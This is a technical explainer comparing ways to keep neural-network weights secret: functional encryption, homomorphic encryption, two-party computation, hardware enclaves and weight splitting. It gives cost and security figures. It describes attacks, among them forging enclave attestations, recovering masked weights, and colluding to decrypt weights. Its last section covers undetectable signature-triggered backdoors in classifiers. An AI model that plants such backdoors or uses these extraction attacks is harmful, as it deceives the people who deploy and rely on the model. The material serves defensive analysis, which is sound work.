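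In their estimates, the matrix step takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the total evaluation time, and functional decryption takes nearly all the rest. If the matrix step took only a nanosecond, the whole evaluation would take more than 10²⁴ seconds, over a million times the age of the universe. The new method removes one obstacle but does not reduce the computation that functional encryption itself requires.

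PSE's 2026 roadmap, *Machina iO*, set a third-quarter target for obfuscating programs with inputs of at least 64 bits. Sixty-four bits would cover 16 of those compressed pixels, out of 784 in a whole image. The roadmap was 10% complete when the team was still working on its first-quarter tasks.

Witness encryption, a related tool, may become usable sooner. It locks a message so that anyone with a solution to a given problem can open it, and *Praxis* (November 2026) presents a practical form. But it hides a message, not a program, so it could not be used to run a network with secret weights.

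### Obfuscating only the last step

A weight owner would not necessarily have to obfuscate the whole network. The last item on Suegami's roadmap is a small obfuscated program that checks a proof and decrypts a homomorphic ciphertext, an idea from the first iO candidate in 2013. For a hidden model, it would work like this:

1. The weight owner encrypts the weights homomorphically and gives them to the customer.
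2. The customer runs the network on its own input and gets an encrypted answer. It also produces a short proof that it ran this network correctly.
3. The obfuscated program, which contains the decryption key, checks the proof and decrypts the answer only if the proof is valid.

The proof would prevent the customer from submitting the encrypted weights and having the program decrypt them. The customer could then run every layer of a hidden model without a key authority and without showing anyone its own data. The obfuscated program would be the same size for a large network as for a small one, but its input would include a ciphertext and a proof, which together are far longer than 64 bits. PSE planned to start work on the proof-checking part in the last quarter of 2026 and continue into 2027.

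## What does it cost in time, memory and accuracy?

On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, evaluating a neuron with 100 hidden weights takes about a quarter of a second. That is fast enough for a medical sensor that needs one answer per heartbeat recording. A single matrix from a language model has millions of weights, so evaluating it at the same rate would take half a day for each word or word fragment.

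### Measured times

Kim and colleagues timed their function-hiding scheme on lists of 100 numbers, using a 4.0 GHz Intel Core i7 processor. Encryption took 71.4 milliseconds and decryption took 366.4. Their curve offered only about 80 bits of security, meaning the best known attack takes around 2⁸⁰ steps. Banerjee's *Privacy-Preserving Edge Computing from Pairing-Based Inner Product Functional Encryption* reports times for the same scheme on a 1.8 GHz Raspberry Pi 4B, using a curve with about 126 bits of security. Encryption took 165 milliseconds and decryption took 266, so decryption was faster than in Kim's test despite the weaker machine and much higher security.

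Better software made the pairings faster. A pairing has two stages, a long loop called the Miller loop and a final exponentiation. The evaluator needs only the product of the pairings in a neuron, so it can multiply the results of the loops and do the final exponentiation once. This made the pairings up to 2.35 times faster, and sharing part of the loop as well brought the total speedup to about 3.4 times.

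On a 2.7 GHz Core i7, the quadratic scheme of Ryffel and colleagues, which leaves the weights readable, took 12.1 seconds to encrypt a 784-pixel image and 2.97 seconds to evaluate the network. Making the functional keys took 94 milliseconds, and searching for the outputs took 24 milliseconds. Encryption, the slowest step, runs on the input provider's device, which in the spam example is the sender's phone or computer. The sender encrypts each message only once, however many functional keys the server holds.

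Schemes without pairings can be much faster. *cuFE* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses an inner-product scheme based on ring learning with errors, a version of learning with errors that uses polynomials. Decrypting one weighted sum of 785 numbers took 17.97 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and 0.96 milliseconds on an RTX 2060 graphics card. The paper also reports that the card classified 100 inputs against 591 stored vectors in 688 milliseconds. However, its times for the separate operations add up to about 688 milliseconds for a single input, so the figure for 100 may be too low. The evaluator needs the weights in readable form here too.

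| System | Hides weights | Hardware | Encryption | Decryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 100 numbers | yes | 4.0 GHz Core i7 | 71.4 ms | 366.4 ms |
| Banerjee, 100 numbers | yes | Raspberry Pi 4B | 165 ms | 266 ms |
| Ryffel and colleagues, 784 pixels, 40 neurons | no | 2.7 GHz Core i7 | 12.1 s | 2.97 s |
| Han and colleagues, 785 numbers | no | RTX 2060 | 20.25 ms | 0.96 ms |

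### From one neuron to a layer

Banerjee's 266 milliseconds for 100 weights is 2.66 milliseconds per weight. At that rate, a layer with 784 inputs and 40 neurons, which has 31,360 weights, would take about 83 seconds per image. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in medium-sized language models, has 16.8 million weights and would take about 12 hours per token, the word or word fragment that a language model processes at each step.

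This estimate assumes that the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, that the device computes one neuron at a time, and that the search for each answer stays a small part of the work. The 266 milliseconds include a search with a table of 1,024 entries, and a neuron with 4,096 inputs may need a larger table. But wider neurons also spread the final exponentiation over more weights, so 12 hours is about right for this device.

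A Raspberry Pi is a poor choice for such a layer. *Fast AVX-512 Implementation of the Optimal Ate Pairing on BLS12-381* (Cheng, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2025) presents the fastest published software for a pairing on the same curve. The software uses Intel instructions that perform eight multiplications at once, and a pairing takes about 1.2 million clock cycles, roughly half as many as with the widely used blst library. The Miller loop takes 0.50 million of these cycles, and in a wide neuron it accounts for almost all of the time per weight. On a 4 GHz processor core, each weight would take 0.125 milliseconds and the large matrix 35 minutes. The searches would add about two minutes.

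The evaluator could save more by sharing work across the layer. In blst, about a third of the Miller loop consists of squarings, which all the pairings in a neuron can share. Another quarter depends only on the ciphertext, which is the same for every neuron. If the faster software divides its time similarly, sharing both would reduce the 35 minutes to about 15.

Neurons don't depend on one another, so the work also divides well among many cores. The table leaves out the extra sharing and assumes that 64 cores are 64 times as fast as one.

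| Hardware | Time per weight | 784 × 40 layer | 4,096 × 4,096 matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4B | 2.66 ms | 83 s | 12 hours |
| one core at 4 GHz | 0.125 ms | 3.9 s | 35 minutes |
| 16-core accelerator (about 100-bit security) | 0.061 ms | 1.9 s | 17 minutes |
| 64 cores at 4 GHz | 0.002 ms | 0.06 s | 33 s |

A large server could therefore handle the small layer comfortably. The large matrix would still take about half a minute per token, or about four and a half hours for a 500-token reply, while one core working on readable weights needs a few milliseconds per token. The difference is this large because a pairing takes half a million cycles to do the work of one small multiplication.

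Functional encryption takes time even when it hides only the input. On an ordinary processor, the lattice scheme that Han and colleagues used would take about 0.7 seconds for the 784 × 40 layer, compared with an estimated 3.9 seconds for function hiding. Hiding the weights as well therefore takes perhaps five times as long.

### Accelerators

The table's third row uses the speed of the accelerator that Bahadori and colleagues built in 2021 for the quadratic scheme. It runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the designer can rearrange. Each of its 16 cores computes a pairing in 0.98 milliseconds, and the whole chip draws about 17.5 watts. The accelerator classified an encrypted digit in 87 milliseconds, compared with 1.34 seconds for optimised software on a 2.8 GHz Core i7.

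These times exclude forming the 40 encrypted weighted sums, so they aren't directly comparable with Ryffel and colleagues' 2.97 seconds. The accelerator runs a complete decryption, taking about 8 milliseconds, for each of the ten digits. It would be faster if it reused the pairings for all ten outputs.

Graphics cards speed up pairings less than they speed up neural networks. Each number on the curve BLS12-381 has 381 bits, so a processor that works with 32-bit integers has to split it into 12 pieces and multiply the pieces separately. *ZKProphet* (2025), a study of zero-knowledge proofs on graphics cards, found that 32-bit integer units limit the speed of this kind of arithmetic. Over several generations of NVIDIA cards, the integer speed of each multiprocessor (a block of cores) stayed constant, and performance rose mainly because newer cards had more multiprocessors. Further progress in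 AI chips will not automatically make hidden layers faster, because much of it goes into fast low-precision arithmetic.

The accelerator's curve offers only about 100 bits of security, which also affects these comparisons. For the 128-bit level, *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (Sakemi, Kanno and Wahby, 2026), a draft internet specification, recommends BLS12-381 because so many systems already use it, even though it falls slightly short of 128 bits. It also recommends a curve with a 462-bit prime, which has a greater security margin but is slower. It found no curve that met its criteria at the 192-bit level.

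### What smaller numbers save

The number of entries in the search table is the square root of the largest possible sum. An unsigned 8-bit number is at most 255, so 4,096 products of two such numbers add up to at most 4,096 · 255 · 255, or about 266 million, and the table needs about 16,300 entries. With 4-bit numbers, which are at most 15, the largest sum is 921,600 and the table needs 960 entries, 17 times fewer.

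Banerjee measured 20.4 microseconds for a multiplication in the target group and 10.1 for a squaring. At those speeds, the full search takes about 0.58 seconds with 8-bit numbers and 0.03 with 4-bit ones. But the pairings for the same neuron take about 9.3 seconds in both cases, because the scheme disguises even a 4-bit weight as a 255-bit exponent. Switching from 8 bits to 4 would therefore save only about 6% of the total time.

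The saving is larger for short lists with wide ranges. In Banerjee's heart classifier, which has 188 inputs and a table of 16,384 entries, decryption took 1,004 milliseconds, more than half of it spent on the search. The brain classifier has slightly fewer inputs and a table of the same size, but took 1,567 milliseconds. The extra time is about as long as a second search, probably because the brain classifier's sums can be negative.

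Quadratic functions depend much more on small numbers, because squaring a weighted sum doubles its number of bits. Removing four bits from the pixels and from the weights of both encrypted layers shortens the output by 20 bits: 8 for the pixels, 8 for the first layer's weights and 4 for the second's. This makes a search with a table of matching size about 1,000 times shorter.

With a fixed table, each extra bit eventually doubles the search time. Bahadori and colleagues precomputed a table of 134 million entries, which took nine minutes to build and filled 1.9 gigabytes. With it, their accelerator found any 27-bit output in 0.11 milliseconds and a 38-bit output in 17.5 milliseconds, but a 54-bit output took 18 minutes. Preventing outsiders from learning the output by timing the search is slow for the same reason. For the clothing network, it raised the worst-case time of one decryption from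 37 to 156 milliseconds.

### What smaller numbers cost in accuracy

Accuracy falls only slightly on handwritten digits. With 4-bit weights and pixels, Ryffel and colleagues' network came within two percentage points of their best result, and part of that gap comes from using fewer outputs and training against a simulated adversary. Bahadori and colleagues limited pixels to whole numbers up to 4 and reached about 97% accuracy.

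Digits are easy to classify, however. When Bahadori and colleagues used the same settings on pictures of clothing, accuracy was poor. To reach 87.5%, they had to raise the limit on pixel values from 4 to 10 and on first-layer weights from 200 to 1,000, and more than triple the number of hidden neurons. Classification then took more than four times as long as for digits.

Banerjee's classifiers for heart and brain signals were right about 80% of the time, on test sets in which half the recordings were abnormal. Each classifier is a single neuron, which probably limits accuracy more than the rounding does. All of these experiments used networks much smaller than a language model, so they provide little evidence about how well a language model would work with a coarsely rounded first layer.

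### Memory and network traffic

In the scheme of Kim and colleagues, each weight in a functional key becomes a point on the elliptic curve. On BLS12-381, such a point has two coordinates of 48 bytes each, so a one-byte weight grows to 96 bytes. Each number in the input becomes a 192-byte point in the second group. The table applies these sizes to the two layers.

| | 784 × 40 layer | 4,096 × 4,096 matrix |
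|---|---|---|
| Readable 8-bit weights | 31 kB | 16.8 MB |
| Functional keys | 3.0 MB | 1.6 GB |
| Ciphertext for one input | 151 kB | 787 kB |
| Secret matrix B* | 20 MB | 537 MB |
| Time to encrypt one input on a Raspberry Pi | 1.3 s | 6.6 s |

Storing only one coordinate of each point, plus one bit to identify the other, would halve the first two encrypted sizes, but the evaluator would have to calculate the missing coordinates.

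Memory is less of an obstacle than time. A modern server can easily hold 1.6 gigabytes, and the search table for a neuron with 4,096 8-bit inputs takes only about 9 megabytes. The secret matrix is harder to accommodate because every encrypting device must store it. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, setup also takes about 69 billion multiplications. The structured matrix of Wan and colleagues reduces the stored secret for that layer from hundreds of megabytes to under 400 kilobytes.

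### An authority that everyone has to trust

Panzade and Takabi found that research on machine learning with functional encryption generally assumes a trusted, independent key authority. *Leveraging Functional Encryption and Deep Learning for Privacy-Preserving Traffic Forecasting* also requires that the evaluator not collude with the authority, because together they could read the drivers' locations.

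In that traffic system, the authority can go offline once it has handed out the keys. With function hiding, a trusted party has to encrypt every input, so it needs enough computing power to keep up with demand and must protect the master key for as long as the weights are valuable. At 6.6 seconds per token, a Raspberry Pi would encrypt the inputs to the large matrix too slowly for a conversation, even if evaluation took no time.

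If the master key is stolen, the weight owner can choose a new one, but an evaluator that has kept the old functional keys could still use the stolen key to read the weights from them. Putting the encryption service in the customer's building would shorten the delay, but it would also put the master key where the owner didn't want the weights to be readable.

### New weights need new keys

Companies often update their models, and each update requires new functional keys. Changing even one weight affects the whole row, because the secret matrix B mixes the weights. In the toy example, the row (2, 1) becomes (3, 4) after multiplication by B. Changing the second weight from 1 to 2 changes both numbers, giving (4, 6).

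To make new keys, the authority needs n + 1 exponentiations for each neuron. These are in the first group, where each takes less than the 1.62 milliseconds that Banerjee measured for one in the second group. On a Raspberry Pi, new keys would therefore take at most 51 seconds for the small layer and seven and a half hours for the large matrix. An authority would use faster machines, but it would still have to send every evaluator another 1.6 gigabytes.

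The old keys also still work on new ciphertexts. An evaluator could keep using a version that the owner wanted to withdraw, for example over a safety problem, or compare the outputs of the two versions to learn what had changed. To disable the old keys, the authority has to replace the master key, reissue the functional keys for every layer that used it, and send new secrets to everyone who encrypts. Function hiding therefore suits a model that stays the same for months better than one that changes every week.

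### Square activations

The quadratic scheme also restricts the network's design. The encrypted part can contain weighted sums and squares, but not ReLU or max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. A company whose trained network uses either operation has to replace it and usually retrain the network. Ryffel and colleagues note that networks built from polynomials are satisfactorily accurate on relatively simple tasks.

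A function-hiding inner-product layer avoids this restriction because the evaluator itself applies the activation function. The original network therefore keeps its accuracy, apart from rounding errors.

### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer would break every pairing-based scheme, so an evaluator could store its functional keys now and recover the weights once one exists. This may not worry the owner of a model that will be obsolete in a few years. It may matter more to input providers, because the evaluator can also store their ciphertexts, and data such as medical records can remain sensitive for a lifetime.

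Some functional encryption schemes use lattice cryptography that resists quantum attacks, but the two that Panzade and Takabi describe in detail depend on discrete logarithms. Their description of functional encryption as lattice-based and quantum-resistant therefore doesn't apply to those two schemes.

Quantum-resistant schemes are becoming more practical. Han and colleagues implemented one on a graphics card, and Roy and Dutta set out to implement another in *Toward Practical Lattice-based Unbounded Inner Product Functional Encryption* (2025). But the fast lattice scheme reveals the weights to the evaluator, and Ünal's result rules out function hiding with unlimited keys for the usual lattice designs. For now, a weight owner who wants function hiding at a practical speed has to use a pairing-based scheme.

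## How does it compare with other ways of hiding weights?

Hardware enclaves are the only method in this comparison that has hidden the weights of large language models at close to full speed. They reduce throughput by a few per cent, while function hiding would take about half a minute per token for a single large matrix, even on 64 processor cores. However, an enclave's security depends on its chip, and researchers have broken current enclaves with equipment costing under $1,000.

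The other methods are homomorphic encryption with encrypted weights, secure two-party computation, and splitting the weights so that the owner keeps a small but decisive share. They differ in who learns the result, whether the weight owner must stay online, what their security depends on, and how fast they run.

### Homomorphic encryption with encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a language model run on encrypted weights or encrypted inputs, as *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) explains. The largest systems encrypt the inputs. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) presents a server that runs an eight-billion-parameter model on encrypted prompts, but the server can read all the weights.

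Encrypting the weights as well slows down every multiplication. In the scheme that Rizomiliotis and colleagues used, a ciphertext consists of two polynomials. Multiplying it by an encrypted weight, unlike a readable one, produces a third polynomial, which the server needs a slow extra step to remove. They estimate that this makes a multiplication 19 to 34 times slower, depending on the settings. Noise in the ciphertext also grows faster, which limits how many layers the server can compute in a row.

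Their remedy was to leave most weights readable. If an encrypted weight takes 19 times as long to process as a readable one, revealing 80% of the weights cuts the average time per weight from 19 to 0.2·19 + 0.8·1 = 4.6 times that of a readable weight. This agrees with the fourfold speedup they report for their CIFAR-10 network.

The holder of the secret key has to decrypt the result, and if the weights and the input are encrypted under the same key, that party could decrypt the weights too. A customer who runs the model on its own machines therefore cannot have the key and must ask someone else to decrypt every answer.

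### Two-party computation

Secure two-party computation lets a customer and a model company calculate a result together without the customer revealing its input or the company revealing its weights. In *SecONNds* (Balla, 2025), the customer encrypts its numbers homomorphically, and the company multiplies them by its own unencrypted weights to compute weighted sums. For ReLU, each side holds a random-looking share of every number, and the two exchange messages to compare the shares bit by bit. SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, took 2.8 seconds per image with a graphics card, and the two sides exchanged 420 mebibytes of data.

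The weights stay on the company's server, which does most of the computation. This approach protects the customer's data from the company, but it does not let the company run the model on someone else's machine.

Garbled circuits come closer to that goal, because the company scrambles the network and the customer evaluates it. The customer gets the labels for its input through oblivious transfer, in which the company offers two labels and the customer takes one without revealing which. The company therefore never sees the input, whereas function hiding requires someone other than the customer to see and encrypt it.

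*Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (Cheerla, Ben Othmane and Morozov, 2025) timed a two-layer network with three inputs. The network took 0.24 milliseconds without protection and 39 milliseconds, about 161 times as long, when run as a garbled circuit. A homomorphic version that encrypted only the input was more than 20,000 times slower than the unprotected network, partly because it used ciphertexts with room for 8,192 numbers to hold only three.

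The garbled version sent 3.76 mebibytes for this tiny network, and the company has to garble a new circuit for every query. The traffic grows with the number of weights. With only one 128-bit label per weight, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would need 268 megabytes per token, and a real circuit would need more because it uses many gates for each multiplication. Cheerla and colleagues list several two-party systems for language models, such as Sigma, that replace garbled circuits with techniques better suited to that scale.

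### Hardware enclaves

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is protected hardware of the kind NVIDIA offers. When it starts, the hardware signs a report, called an attestation, of the software it has loaded. The weight owner checks the report, releases the key to the weights, and can then go offline. The enclave runs the network and returns an ordinary answer.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a model with 229 billion parameters on four of NVIDIA's B200 processors and lost about 1.5% of throughput. The loss is small because the chip does its arithmetic on unencrypted numbers. Only communication slows down. For example, each command that the main processor sends to the graphics processor takes about 12 microseconds longer. Badly configured software that sends these commands one at a time can lose 30 to 40%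 of throughput.

The two work at the company Confidential.ai, and they measured speed but did not test security. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports similar slowdowns of 4 to 8% on NVIDIA's older H100 and under 10% on ordinary processors for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

The security is more doubtful when the operator owns the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. It cost them under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment. Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same place always looks the same once encrypted. They recovered a key used to authenticate the machine's attestations by matching these patterns while the processor was signing.

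With this key, they could sign false reports. They ran graphics-processor workloads with no protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation check. A weight owner relying on that check would have sent its decryption key to an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD treat attacks that require physical access as out of scope, and Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the hardware is in a physically secure place. This helps if the machine belongs to a large cloud provider, but the weight owner doesn't control a customer's own data centre.

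Attackers can also observe the chip from outside. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes attacks that recover an enclave's secrets from the pages of memory it requests or from instructions the processor runs ahead of time. It says nobody has systematically studied such leaks for language models inside enclaves. *Kraken* (2026) presents a first demonstration that a graphics card running a language model leaks information through radio emissions detectable at a distance. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracts weights by studying encrypted data.

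Function hiding is less exposed to these attacks. The evaluator's machine never holds readable weights, so monitoring the chip reveals only what the evaluator could already read from memory. Only the devices that hold the master secret key still need protection.

### Splitting the weights

SLIP, which Refael and colleagues developed at Microsoft, gives the evaluator most of each protected matrix and leaves a small share with the weight owner. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components, ordered from largest to smallest. The owner keeps the largest few. In tests on Llama 2, Phi-2 and GPT-2, removing fewer than ten components from one matrix could raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from about 10 to thousands.

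For the toy weights, (2, 1) and (1, 3), the largest component is roughly (1, 2) and (2, 3). If the owner keeps that, the evaluator gets the rest, (1, −1) and (−1, 0). The evaluator can't work out the owner's part from its own part alone, but it could do so from the layer's inputs and outputs. For example, it might see the layer's input, (3, 2), and then receive the sums, (8, 9), as input to the next layer. After enough queries, it can solve for the complete weights and subtract its own share to get the owner's.

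SLIP prevents this by hiding the numbers that pass between the layers:

1. Before the query, the owner picks a random mask, say (40, 70). It multiplies the evaluator's share by the mask and gets (−30, −40), which it saves.
2. The owner adds the mask to the layer's input, (3, 2), and sends (43, 72).
3. The evaluator multiplies (43, 72) by its share and returns (−29, −43).
4. The owner subtracts (−30, −40), which leaves (1, −3). Its own share gives (7, 12), so the sums are (8, 9).
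5. The owner applies the activation function and masks the result for the next layer with fresh random numbers.

All arithmetic is modulo a prime. If the prime is 101, each masked value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, whatever the real input was. The input (10, 20) with the mask (33, 52) would also have produced (43, 72). The message therefore gives the evaluator no equation that narrows down the input, however much computing power the evaluator has.

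The masks help only if the evaluator doesn't see both the input and the output of a layer. In the 2024 design, the owner splits some layers and the evaluator runs the others on plain numbers. When a single split layer sits between two ordinary ones, the evaluator sees its input and output and can set up the same equations as before. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that splits every layer, so the evaluator sees only the network's input and final output.

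They also added a check against false replies. The owner keeps a secret random row, say (5, 9), and multiplies it by the evaluator's share in advance to get (−4, −5). A correct reply must satisfy 5·(−29) + 9·(−43) = −4·43 − 5·72, and here both sides equal −532. A false reply passes with probability 1/p, where p is the prime, and each further secret row divides that probability by p.

The proof relies on the hypothesis, supported by experiments, that the evaluator's share is no more useful for copying the model than ordinary queries. Refael and colleagues tried to repair the exposed part of Phi-2 by training it on a public dataset, but failed when the evaluator did 92% to 97.5% of the work. An attacker with more data might do better. They also showed that hiding only one component is unsafe, because the evaluator can solve for it after a few queries.

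In a simulation of a simplified Llama 2, a query took about 0.22 seconds, and the owner did 1.5% of the operations, not counting the preparation of masks. To find a mask's effect, the owner has to multiply it by the evaluator's entire share, which takes as much arithmetic as the evaluator's own step. The owner can do this in advance but needs a new mask for each query.

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) showed in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that building masks from a small stock of prepared ones is unsafe. Suppose every mask is a multiple of (4, 7), as (40, 70) is. The evaluator can calculate 7·43 − 4·72 = 13 from the masked inputs 43 and 72. The mask cancels, so the evaluator learns that seven times the first input minus four times the second is 13.

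Saini and colleagues used this weakness against a design that shuffles the weights and keeps the secret order in an enclave. They recovered the secrets of one layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 in about six minutes. The model took 187 seconds to produce its first token when the enclave calculated fresh masks, compared with 3.61 seconds when it used the stock of masks. They list SLIP among the systems with the same masking pattern, but its published protocol picks each mask at random and so avoids the flaw.

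| Method | Who reads the result | Must the weight owner stay online? | What the protection rests on | Measured example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function hiding | evaluator | no, but someone with the secret key must encrypt each input | hard problems in pairing groups | neuron with 188 inputs, 1 s on a Raspberry Pi |
| Homomorphic encryption of the weights | holder of the secret key | only if it holds that key | lattice problems | CIFAR-10 classifier, four times faster with 80% of weights revealed |
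| Two-party computation | customer | yes | lattice problems and oblivious transfer | SqueezeNet, 2.8 s |
| Garbled circuit | customer | yes | symmetric encryption and oblivious transfer | network with three inputs, 0.04 s |
| Enclave | customer | no, once it has released the key | the chip and its physical security | 229 billion parameters, 1.5% slower |
| SLIP | both | yes | random masks, and the hypothesis about the exposed share | simplified Llama 2, 0.22 s (simulated) |

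### A plain result without asking anyone

Functional encryption and enclaves are the only methods in the table that let the evaluator's machine produce a readable answer while the weight owner is offline. Functional encryption does so without relying on a chip maker, and it also limits the evaluator to the permitted functions.

Unlike a functional key, a homomorphic decryption key opens any ciphertext, including one that a dishonest server has substituted for the result. *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) turns this into an attack on a system with three parties. A client encrypts its data under one key, a model company encrypts its weights under another, and a hired server computes the result, which is encrypted under both keys. The company and the client each do part of the decryption, and only the client sees the answer.

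In the toy case, the server should return an encryption of (8, 9). If it is working with the client, it can return an encryption of the weights (2, 1) instead. The company can't tell this ciphertext from any other, so it helps decrypt it, and the client reads the weights. The server and client can repeat this until they have the whole model. The company can't prevent this by checking the decrypted answer first, because it would then learn the client's private result.

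To address this, Sperling and Kulkarni mix test values into the client's ciphertext, in positions the server doesn't know. The server has to apply a secret random function to them while it computes the real result. The company completes the decryption only if the client can prove that the test results are right.

For a model with about 32,000 weights, the reported chance of failing to detect theft is 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸ when test values take up 0.2% of the space in each ciphertext. This matches (511/512)³²⁷⁶⁸, the chance of stealing 32,768 weights without disturbing a test value if one position in 512 holds a test. But by the same formula, a server that stole only 100 weights would escape detection about 82% of the time.

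This substitution would not work with functional encryption, because the server has no functional key that returns a weight and nobody helps it decrypt. The server could still send the client a false answer. Function hiding is also vulnerable to collusion between the server and any client that holds the secret encryption key.

### Where functional encryption could win

Functional encryption is most promising for computing a small linear score on data from the weight owner's own devices. For example, a company could hire a host to watch its sensors' readings for signs of failure. The sensors encrypt their readings, and the host computes the score and raises the alarm, even if the company is offline. Once the host has its functional key, each encrypted list of 100 readings takes about 19 kilobytes, far less than the garbled circuit for three inputs. Functional encryption also suits a host whose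 hardware has no enclave, or whose staff could tamper with one.

Branch offices could use the same arrangement to score loan applications with a secret formula. A linear score is crude on raw data, but an open network can prepare the data first. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides image and audio classifiers in this way. The user runs a large public network that turns the input into a list of features, then encrypts the features for a small private classifier. The server knows this classifier's weights and evaluates it homomorphically in 0.4 to 2.2 seconds.

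A function-hiding layer could replace the classifier if the classifier were linear, and the host would then read the score itself. But Wei and colleagues warn that exposed features can make the private part easier to copy, because they already leave out much of what is irrelevant to the task. A linear layer is even easier to copy, because anyone who knows the features can solve for its weights.

Functional encryption also suits offline filtering, because a mail server has to act on the filter's answer at once. Hiding the filter's weights would make it harder for the host to help spammers get around it. However, function hiding requires every sender to have the secret encryption key, so the weights could be hidden when filtering messages within one organisation, but a filter for mail from the public would have to leave them readable.

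Functional encryption is not yet practical for language models. It takes too long per token, and function hiding for weighted sums can cover only one layer, whose weights a customer who chooses the inputs could work out. A company that wants to install a language model on a customer's machines therefore has to choose between an enclave, which the customer might break open, and splitting the model with the customer, which requires the company to stay online for every token.

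### A part that nobody can inspect

A customer who cannot read some of the weights also cannot check them. The main worry is a backdoor, which makes a network misbehave on inputs that contain a secret trigger. *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators* (Ganji, 2025) points out that backdoors remain possible when both the user's data and the model are encrypted.

Testing a network's answers may not reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures. The classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, and nobody without the signing key can feasibly find such an input. Someone who could read the network might notice the part that checks signatures, but encryption would hide it. For one training method, the paper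 also describes a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who reads the weights.

A single linear layer cannot check a signature, but it can contain a simpler trigger, such as a very large weight on a corner pixel that is normally blank in pictures of handwritten digits. Anyone who knew about the weight could change the result by brightening that pixel. The customer could discover the weight by testing each pixel separately, but the same tests would reveal the whole layer.

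An independent key authority could examine the weights before issuing the functional keys, if the owner trusted it to see them. With an enclave, an auditor could examine the weights once and record their fingerprint. The enclave's software could then check the fingerprint at start-up, and attestation could prove that the customer's machine was running the same weights.
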